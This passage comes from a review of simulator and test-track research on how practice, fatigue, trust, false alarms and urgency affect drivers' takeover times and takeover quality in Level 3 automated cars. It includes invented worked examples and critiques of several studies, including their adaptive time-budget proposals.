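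Gold's learning curve predicts that drivers will respond 0.69 seconds faster to the third request than to the first. The drivers here were 0.41 seconds faster in the simple situation and 1.22 seconds faster in the complex one, so practice could plausibly account for the whole improvement. The comparison is rough, because the participants had already seen two demonstration requests and 19 of the 22 had taken part in earlier experiments on automated driving. It still suggests that any slowing from fatigue was modest as long as the drivers stayed awake. In the complex situation, even the drop in response time between the alert and fatigued states narrowly missed statistical significance, since a difference that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

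The drivers in the last row took more than a second longer to respond than the fatigued drivers, although practice should have made them slightly faster still. One driver at this stage needed 6.67 seconds just to put their hands on the wheel. However, the row contains only six takeovers, and most drivers never got that sleepy. The averages in the last two rows therefore come from different mixtures of drivers, and the few who got that sleepy may have been slower all along.

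Even so, this is the best evidence here that later responses can be slower. It also suggests that the danger begins fairly abruptly as drivers near sleep, instead of building steadily with boredom. That matters because the availability checks in Regulation 157 should detect a sleeping driver, but a bored driver will pass them.

### Why practice and fatigue are hard to separate

Kreuzmair and colleagues tied each request to the driver's fatigue, but the same problem arises in any single drive with regular requests, because the number of requests and the time on the road rise together. Comparing an early response with a late one therefore measures the combined effect of both.

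An invented example shows how they can combine. Suppose a driver's takeover time in seconds is

T = a − 0.5 ln(n) + 0.01t

where n is the number of the request and t is the minutes since the drive began. The middle term is a learning curve like Gold's but slightly flatter, and the last adds a hundredth of a second for every minute of monotony. If a is 3 seconds and a request comes every 10 minutes, the times are as follows.

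| Request | Minutes driven | Saved by practice | Added by fatigue | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.00 s | 0.10 s | 3.10 s |
| Second | 20 | 0.35 s | 0.20 s | 2.85 s |
| Third | 30 | 0.55 s | 0.30 s | 2.75 s |
| Fifth | 50 | 0.80 s | 0.50 s | 2.70 s |
| Eighth | 80 | 1.04 s | 0.80 s | 2.76 s |
| Tenth | 100 | 1.15 s | 1.00 s | 2.85 s |
| Fifteenth | 150 | 1.35 s | 1.50 s | 3.15 s |

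The driver's responses get faster until the fifth request and then get slower. Practice shortens her response time by less with each request, while fatigue adds a tenth of a second each time, so from the sixth request onwards fatigue adds more time than practice removes. By the fifteenth request, after two and a half hours, she responds more slowly than she did at the start.

A researcher's conclusion would depend on when the experiment ended. If it ended after half an hour, the researcher would report that repetition makes drivers faster. Between the third request and the eighth, practice would shorten the response by another half-second, but fatigue would lengthen it by about as much. A researcher who compared those two requests would find a difference of only 0.01 seconds and might conclude that neither practice nor fatigue matters.

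If all drivers received a request every 10 minutes, adding more drivers would not separate the effects of practice and fatigue. Regression could separate them only by assuming that the effect of practice is logarithmic and the effect of fatigue is linear, and other shapes might fit the data equally well.

Varying the spacing between requests solves the problem, at least in a hypothetical case where one group receives a request every 5 minutes and another every 20.

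| Group and request | Minutes driven | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes, fourth request | 20 | 2.51 s |
| Every 20 minutes, first request | 20 | 3.20 s |
| Every 20 minutes, fourth request | 80 | 3.11 s |

At minute 20, both groups have driven for equally long, so the 0.69-second gap between them comes from practice with three extra requests. The 0.60-second gap at the fourth request comes from an extra hour of monotonous driving, since both groups have had equal practice by then.

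If each takeover makes real drivers more alert, as Radlmayr suggests, the comparison becomes harder to interpret. The group with a request every 5 minutes would have both more practice and less fatigue, so the gap at minute 20 would exaggerate the benefit of practice. Fatigue might depend more on the time since the last request than on the length of the whole drive. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to mix long and short gaps between requests within a drive, as Radlmayr did, but over more requests and several hours. Kreuzmair and colleagues propose simpler ways to measure fatigue alone, such as training drivers until they stop improving or giving each driver only one request.

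### Breaking the monotony

Giving bored drivers something to do may keep them more alert, but it could also slow their takeovers. Gonçalves and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which people supervising the car yawned or closed their eyes for long periods more often than people using multimedia. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, however, handheld devices and hands-free visual tasks both slowed drivers by more than the average delay that Radlmayr measured after half an hour of monotony.

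UDV concludes that drivers should not spend more than 15 minutes in Level 3 automation with nothing to do. It suggests giving them a task that the vehicle controls and could stop when they need to take over. The 15-minute limit is based on the drivers' visible tiredness, which rose significantly between minutes 10 and 15, rather than on a slowdown in their takeovers.

A car could also hand back control for a few minutes at planned times. The manual drivers in Braunschweig who had slept normally showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour, so regular spells of driving should help to keep people alert. A 2019 experiment by Wu and colleagues with 115 drivers also supports this. *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, reports that an emergency shortly after the takeover request made those drivers more alert. Neither result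 shows that a planned spell of driving shortens the next takeover time.

Monitoring requests, which ask drivers to watch the road without taking over, would interrupt them less. The requests would probably have to be brief, because watching for hazards is dull and drivers got worse at it over 40 minutes. If takeovers did become faster, it might be because drivers had just been looking at the road rather than because they were less tired.

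The same doubt applies to the voice assistant that Mahajan and colleagues tested, though it did affect takeovers as well as alertness. Twenty-four people each took two simulated drives, one with an assistant that talked about the traffic and surroundings and one without. They received a takeover request near the end of each drive. With the assistant, they were more alert and looked at the road and traffic signals more often. The researchers estimated that it made a timely takeover 39% more likely, which doesn't mean that takeover times fell by 39%. The assistant also talked about the traffic, so drivers may have responded sooner because they already knew what was around them.

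Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer held short phone conversations with drivers about their experience of a traffic collision. The conversations upset the drivers, and they drove worse after taking over.

In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added the smell of peppermint to the sound of a takeover request after 20 minutes of monotonous driving. Technical problems left them with 33 of 54 planned takeovers, from 18 people, and they treat the results as ideas for further research. Every request came after the same length of drive, so the experiment can't show whether longer drives slow people down. The researchers also don't claim that peppermint counteracts fatigue.

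If the car cannot keep the driver alert, it can give her more time to respond. UDV recommends adjusting the warning to the driver's condition, and Liang and colleagues propose setting each time budget to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer, though they caution that too long a budget can reduce alertness. UDV considers 12 to 15 seconds sufficient for most drivers who have had nothing to do for more than half an hour, but Regulation 157 allows the car to start its emergency stop after 10 seconds.

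## The case that trust and needless requests slow the response

A driver can be alert and well practised and still take over slowly because she sees no reason to hurry. Experience with the car could lead her to this view in two ways. If it has always warned her in good time, she may come to trust it, watch the road less and respond more slowly to the next request. If many of its requests have proved needless, she may stop taking them seriously, as people do with an alarm that keeps going off needlessly.

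Experiments provide evidence that trust can slow drivers' responses, in one case by more than a second. It is much less clear that repeated requests raise trust enough to slow responses noticeably. The argument that needless requests make drivers slower to respond to later ones has barely been tested in Level 3 cars. On a test track, people who received a single needless request watched the road more afterwards.

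### What researchers mean by trust

Many researchers follow Lee and See (2004) in defining a driver's trust as her attitude that the car will help her reach her goal when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the car can do. A driver who trusts the car too much relies on it where it is likely to fail, while one who trusts it too little drives herself when the car would drive more safely.

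Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. Kraus paused the simulator and asked drivers to rate several statements from 1 to 7. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked a single question aloud eight times per drive, so drivers could answer without stopping. Other researchers infer trust from behaviour, especially how much drivers look at the road.

In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) found no connection between drivers' trust ratings and their behaviour. Ebinger and colleagues report that earlier studies disagreed on whether drivers who trust the automation watch the road less.

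### Whether trusting drivers take over later

The clearest evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler with 40 people. Before a simulated 17-minute motorway drive in a Level 3 car, one group received information meant to promote trust and the other information meant to lower it. Both groups had a non-driving task during the drive, and in one critical situation they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

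The drivers whose trust had been promoted took control 1.15 seconds later on average, and their smallest time margin before a collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If there were 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about 2% of the time. The delay is probably due to where the drivers had been looking, since those who reported more trust spent more time looking at their task and less at the road or the instruments.

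The delay is slightly longer than the 1.00 second by which drivers speed up between their first and second requests in the meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. But no group received neutral information, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the trust-promoted group being slow and how much from the other group being unusually wary. The information may also have changed more than trust. If the trust-lowering version described the car's weaknesses, drivers who read it also knew what to look out for.

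In two other situations, where taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the group with promoted trust, according to the published abstract. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of trust, in which drivers who trust the car more would overrule it less often.

Payre and colleagues (2016), in *Fully Automated Driving*, compared 69 drivers' levels of trust with their reaction times in a simulated emergency. Half the drivers had been given simple practice with the system and half more elaborate practice. Drivers with higher trust reacted more slowly after simple practice, but the researchers found no such correlation after elaborate practice. They concluded that better training could offset the harm from excessive trust.

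That conclusion goes a little beyond the result. With about 35 people in a group, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the link could have been almost as strong after elaborate practice and still gone undetected. The simulated car was also fully automated, so participants had less reason to stay ready than they would in a Level 3 car.

Other evidence supports this less directly. *Do you trust me?* (2023) cites studies that link higher trust to longer takeover times and to drivers failing to act. In its own experiment, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly appeared, although they had used the system on public roads for only a couple of hours. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they did not ask participants about trust, and some drivers may not have had time to react. McDonald and colleagues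 list trust among the factors that affect how well drivers control the car after a takeover, but not among those that significantly affect takeover time.

### What requests do to trust

In experiments, drivers' trust in the automation has mostly risen after repeated takeover requests, even though each request shows that the car has reached a limit and might be expected to lower trust and keep drivers watchful. Gold, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, tested 72 people aged 19 to 79 on a simulated motorway at 120 km/h. After three takeovers, participants trusted the automation more than they had before the drive, although they expected a smaller safety gain from it. Hergeth and colleagues found that requests lowered trust only temporarily among 80 German and Chinese drivers, who ended the experiment with more trust than they started with.

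Kraus tracked the dip and recovery in trust more closely. Thirty-one people, with an average age of 24, played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove and overtook other vehicles. They received one takeover request early in the drive and another at the end. Halfway between the requests, the car malfunctioned for about half of the participants, signalled the problem and stopped at the roadside. The table shows average trust on the 7-point scale, calculated from the published averages for the two groups.

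| | Before the request | Just after taking over | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Second request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

Trust recovered fully after the first request but was still falling after the second, which might mean that a second request does more lasting damage. However, the last rating came soon after the second request, when the experiment ended. It also used seven statements, while the other ratings in the table used five, so some of the final drop could come from the change of questions.

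Trust does seem to recover over a longer series of requests. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describe another experiment by Hergeth's team in which trust fell sharply after the first request but had risen again by the eighth. Drivers who trusted the car more also checked the road less often.

If requests raise trust and trust slows drivers, takeover times should rise with repetition. The 2015 result from Gold and colleagues may still be compatible with the evidence that practice makes drivers faster, because they measured how trust changed in the same people and did not report how it related to takeover time, whereas Körber's team compared different people at the same moment.

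Drivers who trust the car more can be slower to take over than warier drivers, even if both get faster with repeated requests. For example, a wary driver's takeover time might fall from 2.5 seconds at the first request to 2.1 at the second, while a trusting driver's falls from 3.6 to 3.0. Both might also come to trust the car more over that time, but still get faster because practice speeds them up more than the added trust slows them down.

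A rough calculation suggests that growing trust slows drivers less than Körber's experiment implies. The introductory information in that experiment produced a medium difference in trust, conventionally about half a standard deviation, and a delay of 1.15 seconds. Among Kraus's drivers who met no malfunction, trust rose by 0.69 standard deviations before the second request. If delay grew in proportion to trust, that rise would slow a driver by about 1.6 seconds, more than Gold's learning curve predicts a driver would save from five requests. Since drivers in repeated-takeover experiments generally got faster, the information probably slowed Körber's drivers in ways that a gradual rise in trust does not.

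Visible failures reduce trust more than requests do, but this effect fades too. In the Level 3 simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, 40 drivers could watch videos while the car drove. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, then recovered fully among drivers who experienced the failures early in the drive. These drivers watched the road more when the failures began and less once the failures ended. By the end of the drive, the amount they watched the road was not significantly different from the start.

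An explanation can prevent some of the loss of trust. In a second experiment by Kraus, with 47 people, a malfunction did not significantly reduce trust among drivers who had learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and had already experienced one in practice.

### Habituation and deliberate waiting

Habituation is an involuntary weakening of the response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. A driver can also notice a takeover request but choose to wait, because the last few turned out to be unnecessary and she wants to keep reading.

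Habituation and deliberate waiting both lengthen a driver's takeover time, but they delay her at different points. Suppose she normally looks up 0.8 seconds after the request and steers at 2.9 seconds. If she has habituated, she might look up at 1.6 seconds and steer at 3.7. If she is deliberately waiting, she might still look up at 0.8 seconds, see a clear road, go back to her tablet and steer at 5. Her takeover time is longer in the second case, but she checks for danger as early as usual, while the habituated driver checks 0.8 seconds late.

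The remedies differ as well. A new or louder sound may restore the response of a driver who has habituated, but it gives a driver who is waiting on purpose no new reason to hurry. That driver needs fewer unnecessary requests, or a convincing explanation of why the current one matters.

Drivers in Gold's study did not take longer to look up as they received more requests, which is some evidence against habituation over a short series. But every request warned of a real obstacle, so the study did not test how drivers respond after needless requests.

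*Investigating the Influence of Takeover Request Warning Methods on Driver Tension* (Fukuzawa, Watanuki and Kaede, 2025) reports a direct test for habituation at Saitama University in Japan. The 12 participants were all men, with an average age of 22.7. They picked out numbers in order on a small screen while a simulated car drove itself at 30 to 40 km/h in congested traffic. A takeover request came after two to five minutes, and they then drove for two minutes before switching the automation back on. Each session contained eight requests.

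Each request combined a tone, a message and an indicator light. In one condition, all three stayed weak, with a quieter, lower tone, yellow text and a slowly flashing orange light. In another, the researchers strengthened all three at the third and sixth requests, and in the last, they varied the strength of the individual parts.

When all the warnings were weak, participants reported significantly less tension from the third request onwards than at the first. In the other two conditions, tension was significantly lower at the fifth, seventh and eighth requests. When the third and sixth warnings were stronger, tension at those requests was not significantly lower, which fits the idea that changing the signal can temporarily restore the response.

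However, skin conductance on the sole of the foot, a measure of bodily arousal, did not change significantly in any condition. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real change. Participants took over successfully every time, but the researchers did not report how quickly. Lower tension need not mean a slower response, because learning what the alert means and how to handle it should make a driver both less tense and faster.

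Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate choices in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, giving people suggestions from a simulated automated car, such as to avoid a collision or take a different route. One experiment varied how often the suggestions were right and another varied the time available, with 54 people in each. With more than about 3.5 seconds to decide, participants came close to the best choice given the system's accuracy. With less time, they tended to make a simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a possible collision whatever the car suggested.

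The researchers measured what people chose, not how fast they took over. If drivers treat takeover requests the same way, the system's poor record should make them wait mainly when they believe they have time. In an obvious emergency, they would probably act anyway.

### What drivers do after a needless request

A takeover request can seem needless when the driver takes over and finds nothing wrong with the road. The car may have detected an obstacle that isn't there, or it may have reached a real limit that she can't recognise, such as when its cameras can't detect lane markings that she can see. Under Regulation 157, it may also be responding to an unfastened seat belt.

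Suppose a driver believes that nine in ten takeover requests are justified, about as firmly as if she had already seen ten. After five needless requests in a row, her estimate would fall to 9 in 15, or 60%, and after 20 it would be 9 in 30, or 30%. Even then, ignoring the next request would be reckless, because it could be justified. It would be more reasonable for her to look up at once but hurry less if she sees no danger.

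A proper test of this would give groups of drivers different shares of needless requests, then present them all with the same real hazard. Such experiments are scarce for Level 3, and none of the experiments described here timed takeovers in this way. A study would also need roughly 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-second delay, if takeover times vary by about 0.87 seconds, the typical error in Gold's equation.

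The closest evidence comes from two test-track studies by Dresden University of Technology and DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes the first, in which 36 people either did a demanding task on a tablet or watched the road. When the car issued a takeover request for no reason, both groups took over successfully.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes the second study, which compared needless requests with justified ones. Forty-nine people rode in what they believed was a Level 3 car, while a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly steered it with a joystick. After several uneventful laps, some received a takeover request with no apparent cause, and others received one with a message about a sensor malfunction. Participants could read, answer emails or do something else.

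People who received the needless request became more watchful. Over the ten minutes that the researchers analysed, the share of time they spent looking at the road and the controls rose from 35% to about 44%. A justified request had a similar effect. Trust fell somewhat overall, but not significantly more after a needless request than after a justified one.

This is the opposite of what the cry-wolf argument predicts, but a single false alarm is a weak test of it. Drivers may learn from the first false alarm that the car makes mistakes, but may start ignoring its requests only after the fifth or tenth. Participants had their hands on the wheel and were ready to take over after 5.1 seconds on average, but DEKRA does not give separate times for the two kinds of request. The average is much longer than the 1.5 to 1.8 seconds that Zeeb and colleagues found in earlier experiments, perhaps because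 this was the participants' first request and came after a quiet stretch.

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in which alerts were often not followed by a need to take over. Forty-one drivers approached zebra crossings in an automated car. In one condition, the car asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before each crossing, then issued a takeover request only if pedestrians were actually crossing. In the other, it issued the takeover request without the earlier alert.

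Drivers looked at the road when the car asked them to and handled the takeovers better. They also reported more trust and a lower workload. So an alert that often isn't followed by a takeover can stay effective within one session, at least if drivers understand that it is only a precaution. But the early alert also gave drivers several extra seconds to prepare, and looking up takes much less effort than taking over, so the improvement doesn't show that needless takeover requests are harmless.

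People can quickly learn how reliable a system is. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 students videos of an automated car that failed in one, four or six of 20 situations, and the students soon adjusted their trust ratings to match. A driver could probably judge a car's record of needless requests just as quickly, though the students never had to take over.

Collision warnings in manually driven cars are a looser analogy. They too can sound when the driver sees no danger, yet McDonald and colleagues cite research that associates them with 27% fewer crashes. Imperfect warnings can evidently still be useful, but this figure doesn't show whether drivers responded more slowly as false alarms accumulated.

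The comparison may also exaggerate the danger for Level 3. A driver can ignore a false collision warning without consequence, but if she ignores a needless takeover request, the signal escalates and the car eventually stops on the motorway. Because she has to respond whether or not the request is needed, she has less opportunity to learn to ignore requests. But the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop, so she could still learn that she needn't respond immediately.

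### When no request comes

*Under pressure* (2023) describes a silent failure that led to a Tesla recall. A screen fault sometimes stopped the turn signals from working in automated mode, and the car did not notify the user. In a more dangerous case, a car could follow the wrong road marking and drift out of its lane. Ebinger and colleagues point out that even a Level 3 driver must detect failures in the vehicle's systems that affect its performance.

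Many successful takeovers could make it harder for a driver to notice a problem when the car gives no alert. Each one strengthens her expectation that the car will alert her whenever she needs to take over, so she learns to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Practice makes her faster at deciding what to do after an alert, but gives her no experience of noticing a problem without one. If her trust also rises with each request, she will probably look away from the road more.

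Her experience is also weaker evidence than it feels. If the car failed to warn her at one limit in 50, she would still have about a 55% chance of getting a proper warning at 30 limits in a row. If she then concluded that the car always warns her, she would be wrong, but she couldn't tell that from her own experience.

Drivers often fail to take over correctly when the car gives no warning. In the 2022 test-track study, the car drove over a stop line, drifted towards the opposite lane and swerved to avoid an obstacle that didn't exist. TU Dresden counted a takeover as successful if the person responded correctly before reaching the possible collision point. Depending on the situation, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among people using the tablet, compared with 24% to 61% among those who only had to watch the road.

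The 2024 study tested a silent failure, in which the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning a few minutes after each person had received a takeover request. Nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people reacted a little late but avoided leaving the lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Most did not recognise the drift as dangerous, and DEKRA found no major effect on their heart rate variability, an indicator of stress.

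These drivers had become more watchful after the request, but they still spent more than half their time looking away from the road and the controls. Even a driver who is looking at the road may not notice a slow drift. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) asked people in a simulator to supervise automated steering around a bend and take over if necessary to keep the vehicle on the road. The steering developed a fault in every 15-second trial. Participants responded more slowly and less consistently when the fault was subtle, and a listening task that loaded their memory slowed them further.

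That is close to a best case, because the participants were supervising the car and encountered repeated failures. A Level 3 driver may be reading a book and go months without a failure. DGUV, the umbrella organisation for Germany's statutory accident insurers, found in a meta-analysis and a simulator study that non-driving tasks made takeovers less safe, especially when drivers had to recognise for themselves that they needed to take over.

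None of these studies compared how drivers who had answered many requests and drivers who had answered none responded to the same silent failure. The 2024 study comes closest, but every driver in it had received exactly one request. It is therefore unproven, though plausible, that drivers are less prepared for a silent failure after handling many requests well than they were at the start.

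## The case that urgency matters more than repetition

A driver may take over slowly because she has plenty of time. If her car sounds a request well before a motorway exit, she can finish her sentence, check the mirrors and straighten her seat before she touches the wheel. On this view, takeover time depends mostly on how urgent the situation looks, and less on practice or tiredness.

There is good evidence that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to respond. Whether urgency affects takeover time more than repetition does depends on how much the time budget varies between requests. Repetition also tends to make takeovers safer, an effect that takeover time alone does not measure.

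### Ability and motivation

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency with a distinction from Summala's 2000 review of braking in manual driving. Summala separated drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so, and noted that drivers don't always need to react as soon as possible. Ability limits how fast a driver can respond, and motivation determines how close the driver comes to that limit.

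Suppose a driver can take over in 1.5 seconds at best. She might take 1.6 seconds in an emergency but 4 seconds before a planned exit. If practice lowers her best time to 1.2 seconds, her emergency response should get faster, but her response before the exit may not change.

Age provides a partial test of whether ability determines takeover time. Older people have slower simple reactions, so they should take over later if it does. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age in six experiments that compared younger and older groups, some about 50 years apart in age. They suggest that takeover times largely reflect motivation, and that cautious older drivers may respond promptly even when they don't need to. However, McDonald and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which drivers aged 60 to 81 took over significantly later than drivers aged 20 to 35.

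### How much longer drivers take when they have more time

McDonald and colleagues compared average takeover times across studies with time budgets of 3 to 30 seconds. Takeover times were about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second of budget. They report a corresponding increase of 0.33 seconds in the model by Gold and colleagues, which covers budgets of 5 to 7.8 seconds. Research on rear-end emergencies in manual driving suggests a similar increase of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

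Comparing conditions within the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took over 1.35 seconds later on average with a large time budget than with a small one. They then built a statistical model that held other conditions constant, such as surrounding traffic and handheld devices. For a typical experiment, it predicted a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds in highly urgent situations, 2.75 seconds in moderately urgent ones and 3.43 seconds when there was little urgency. Highly urgent mostly meant a collision within 8 seconds, and little urgency meant at least 15 seconds or no foreseeable collision.

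Part of the difference could arise even if drivers don't hurry. A driver who is 3 seconds from a collision cannot record a takeover time of 4 seconds, so short time budgets remove the slowest responses from the average. This probably matters little with budgets of 7 or 8 seconds, because few drivers need that long, but it could exaggerate the effect of the shortest budgets.

Urgency should matter more than repetition when a driver's requests range from planned exits to sudden obstacles, but repetition can matter as much when every request leaves a similar amount of time. The 1.35-second effect of the budget is only about a third larger than the one-second gain from a single earlier takeover. In Gold's data, where budgets ranged only from about 5 to 8 seconds, repetition accounted for slightly more of the variation in takeover time than the budget did. But at 0.27 seconds for each extra second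 of budget, a budget 10 seconds longer would add 2.7 seconds to takeover time, far more than Gold's learning curve predicts a driver would save over five requests.

To combine the two effects in an invented example, suppose that a driver with a 5-second budget takes over in 2.5 seconds at her first request. Suppose also that each extra second of budget adds 0.27 seconds to her takeover time, and that practice saves 1 second by the fifth request, as in Gold's curve.

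| Request | Time budget | Takeover time | Time left before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 s | 2.50 s | 2.50 s |
| Fifth | 5 s | 1.50 s | 3.50 s |
| First | 10 s | 3.85 s | 6.15 s |
| Fifth | 10 s | 2.85 s | 7.15 s |

The practised driver with a 10-second budget responds 0.35 seconds later than the novice with a 5-second budget, yet she has almost three times as long left to deal with the hazard. On these assumptions, she would not match the novice's response time of 2.5 seconds until about her ninth request.

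### What a longer response can mean

If a driver's takeover time rises from 2.5 to 3 seconds over several months, she may be more tired or trust the car more. She may also have learned that her car warns her early and be using the time to check the mirrors. A fall from 3 to 2.5 seconds is just as ambiguous, because it could come from practice or from a late request that startled her.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since drivers respond fastest when a situation is urgent. They cite experiments in which drivers with little time to take over, or with a high mental workload, responded quickly but braked or steered harshly. McDonald and colleagues likewise link having less time to narrower escapes, more crashes and less steady lane keeping. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on giving drivers enough time, and should not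 necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

To tell calm checking from a delayed response, researchers need to know where the driver looked before her first input, how much time she had left and how smoothly she then drove. Two drivers may both act 3 seconds after the request, but one has used the time well, looking up promptly and checking her mirrors before a gentle lane change, while the other has spent the first two seconds looking at a tablet.

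Drivers may even learn from repeated requests how much they need to hurry. Gold found that drivers looked up from their task about 0.07 seconds sooner with a time budget of 5 seconds than with one of 7.78 seconds. They had not yet looked at the road, so they could not have judged the urgency from it. Gold's explanation is that each driver had the same budget every time, and so could tell from earlier requests how urgent the next would be. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that repetition could slow drivers in a car that always warns them early, even as they get better at taking over.

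### What repetition does to takeover quality

Gold also modelled takeover quality, using the same 753 simulator takeovers as for the learning curve. One measure was time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its current speed and course. The lowest value during a takeover shows how close the car came to hitting the obstacle. The table compares the estimated effect of one more second of time budget with that of doubling the number of requests.

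| Measure | One more second of budget | Twice as many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.38 s longer | 0.44 s shorter |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.55 s longer | 0.29 s longer |
| Hardest braking | 1.37 m/s² gentler | 0.85 m/s² gentler |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.21 m/s² lower | 0.24 m/s² lower |

A longer time budget made drivers respond later and repetition made them respond sooner, but both made the takeover safer on all three measures of quality. Measuring only takeover time would make the longer budget look harmful.

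On average, drivers responded both faster and more safely with repetition. About two-thirds of the time they saved became extra margin before a collision. The exact split between the two columns is uncertain because the longest time budget in Gold's data coincided with the most practice.

Crashes also became less likely with repetition. Drivers crashed in 35 of the 753 takeovers. Only repetition and traffic density significantly predicted crashes, and the time budget had no significant effect. Repetition lowered the probability of a crash about as strongly as denser traffic raised it, but its effect was barely significant (p = 0.046). Gold also cautions that simulators are poorly suited to estimating real crash rates, partly because the simulated traffic did not make room for drivers who changed lanes.

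The data also include no driver's first takeover, because every driver had experienced at least one before the test drive. Gold's crash probabilities for a first request are therefore extrapolations, and the first point on the learning curve must be one too. A new owner's first takeover could be slower or more dangerous than the models predict.

McDonald and colleagues report similar improvements in other experiments. Repetition lowered peak sideways acceleration in a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, and made crashes less likely in a 2017 study by Louw, Markkula and colleagues. In another 2017 study, by Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers braked less often after repeated takeovers. Drivers sometimes brake to gain time to decide, so practised drivers may brake less because they decide sooner. Even then, braking less would not always be safer, because a driver with no free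 lane still has to stop.

Steering may take longer to improve than takeover time. In a 2016 experiment described by McDonald and colleagues, Russell and colleagues found that drivers made more steering corrections after a takeover than in ordinary manual driving. This difference disappeared only after ten repetitions, whereas Gold's curve predicts a large drop in takeover time over the first few. A driver could therefore respond promptly to a third request and still steer unsteadily afterwards.

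### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Liang and colleagues propose fitting the time budget to the driver by adding a buffer to her predicted takeover time so that she can complete the manoeuvre. Studies in their 2026 review recommended total budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From these, Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

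Liang and colleagues expect takeover results to follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Too little time leads to rushed manoeuvres or crashes. More time helps up to a point, after which safety stays high but comfort and efficiency decline, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They derived this curve from the literature and have not yet measured its shape.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested how large the buffer should be. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds before they reached a collision ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. After each takeover, participants rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

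No driver crashed, and those who had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked more gently than those with less time. But every takeover request gave drivers 7 seconds, so these were the drivers who responded within about 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were skilled or the traffic was light, so the experiment does not show that giving slower drivers the same 5 to 6 seconds after takeover would help them as much.

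Most participants wanted more than 7 seconds. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds after fast takeovers and 5.30 seconds after slower ones, so Liang and colleagues suggest adding 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. When compared with drivers' preferences, this rule's average error was 13% smaller than the fixed budget's. This is fairly weak evidence for the rule, because a longer fixed budget would probably have matched preferences better too. No participant experienced an adaptive budget, and the researchers acknowledge that learning over the nine takeovers may have affected both the takeover times and the preferences.

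Taken literally, the rule would often shorten a driver's time budget as she gained practice. If her predicted takeover time fell from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds, her budget would fall from 8.85 to 7.85 seconds. But if her predicted time fell from 3.5 to 2.5 seconds, her budget would rise slightly, from 8.80 to 8.85 seconds, because she would qualify for the longer buffer.

Shortening the budget would also make drivers hurry, which could distort the next prediction. Suppose practice makes a driver 1 second faster and the car cuts her budget by 1 second. The shorter budget makes her respond about 0.3 seconds faster again, so the car cuts another 0.3 seconds, then 0.09, and so on. If the buffer stays the same, the budget settles about 1.4 seconds below where it started, and nearly a third of that cut comes from hurrying.

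There are other reasons not to shorten the time budget for practised drivers. They may be tired or face an unfamiliar problem, and even Gold's model predicts individual takeover times only roughly. If the budget stays the same, any speed they gain from practice gives them extra time before the hazard. The main argument for a shorter budget, that very early requests may seem needless, is a reason to avoid excessive budgets for all drivers, not just practised ones.

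A poorly chosen time budget could also complicate legal responsibility. Liang and colleagues point out in their review that if a car gave a driver too little time and she crashed, the fault might lie in the design. If the car routinely gave her too much time, the manufacturer could blame her for responding late, and she could reply that the long budgets had made her complacent.

*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) limits its proposal to situations the car can predict, such as roadworks, severe weather or the end of a stretch where it can drive itself. When a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the car cannot give the driver a comfortable time budget, and Liang leaves such cases to automatic emergency manoeuvres. If the driver does have to act in one of them, she must respond quickly, so practice could help her most there.

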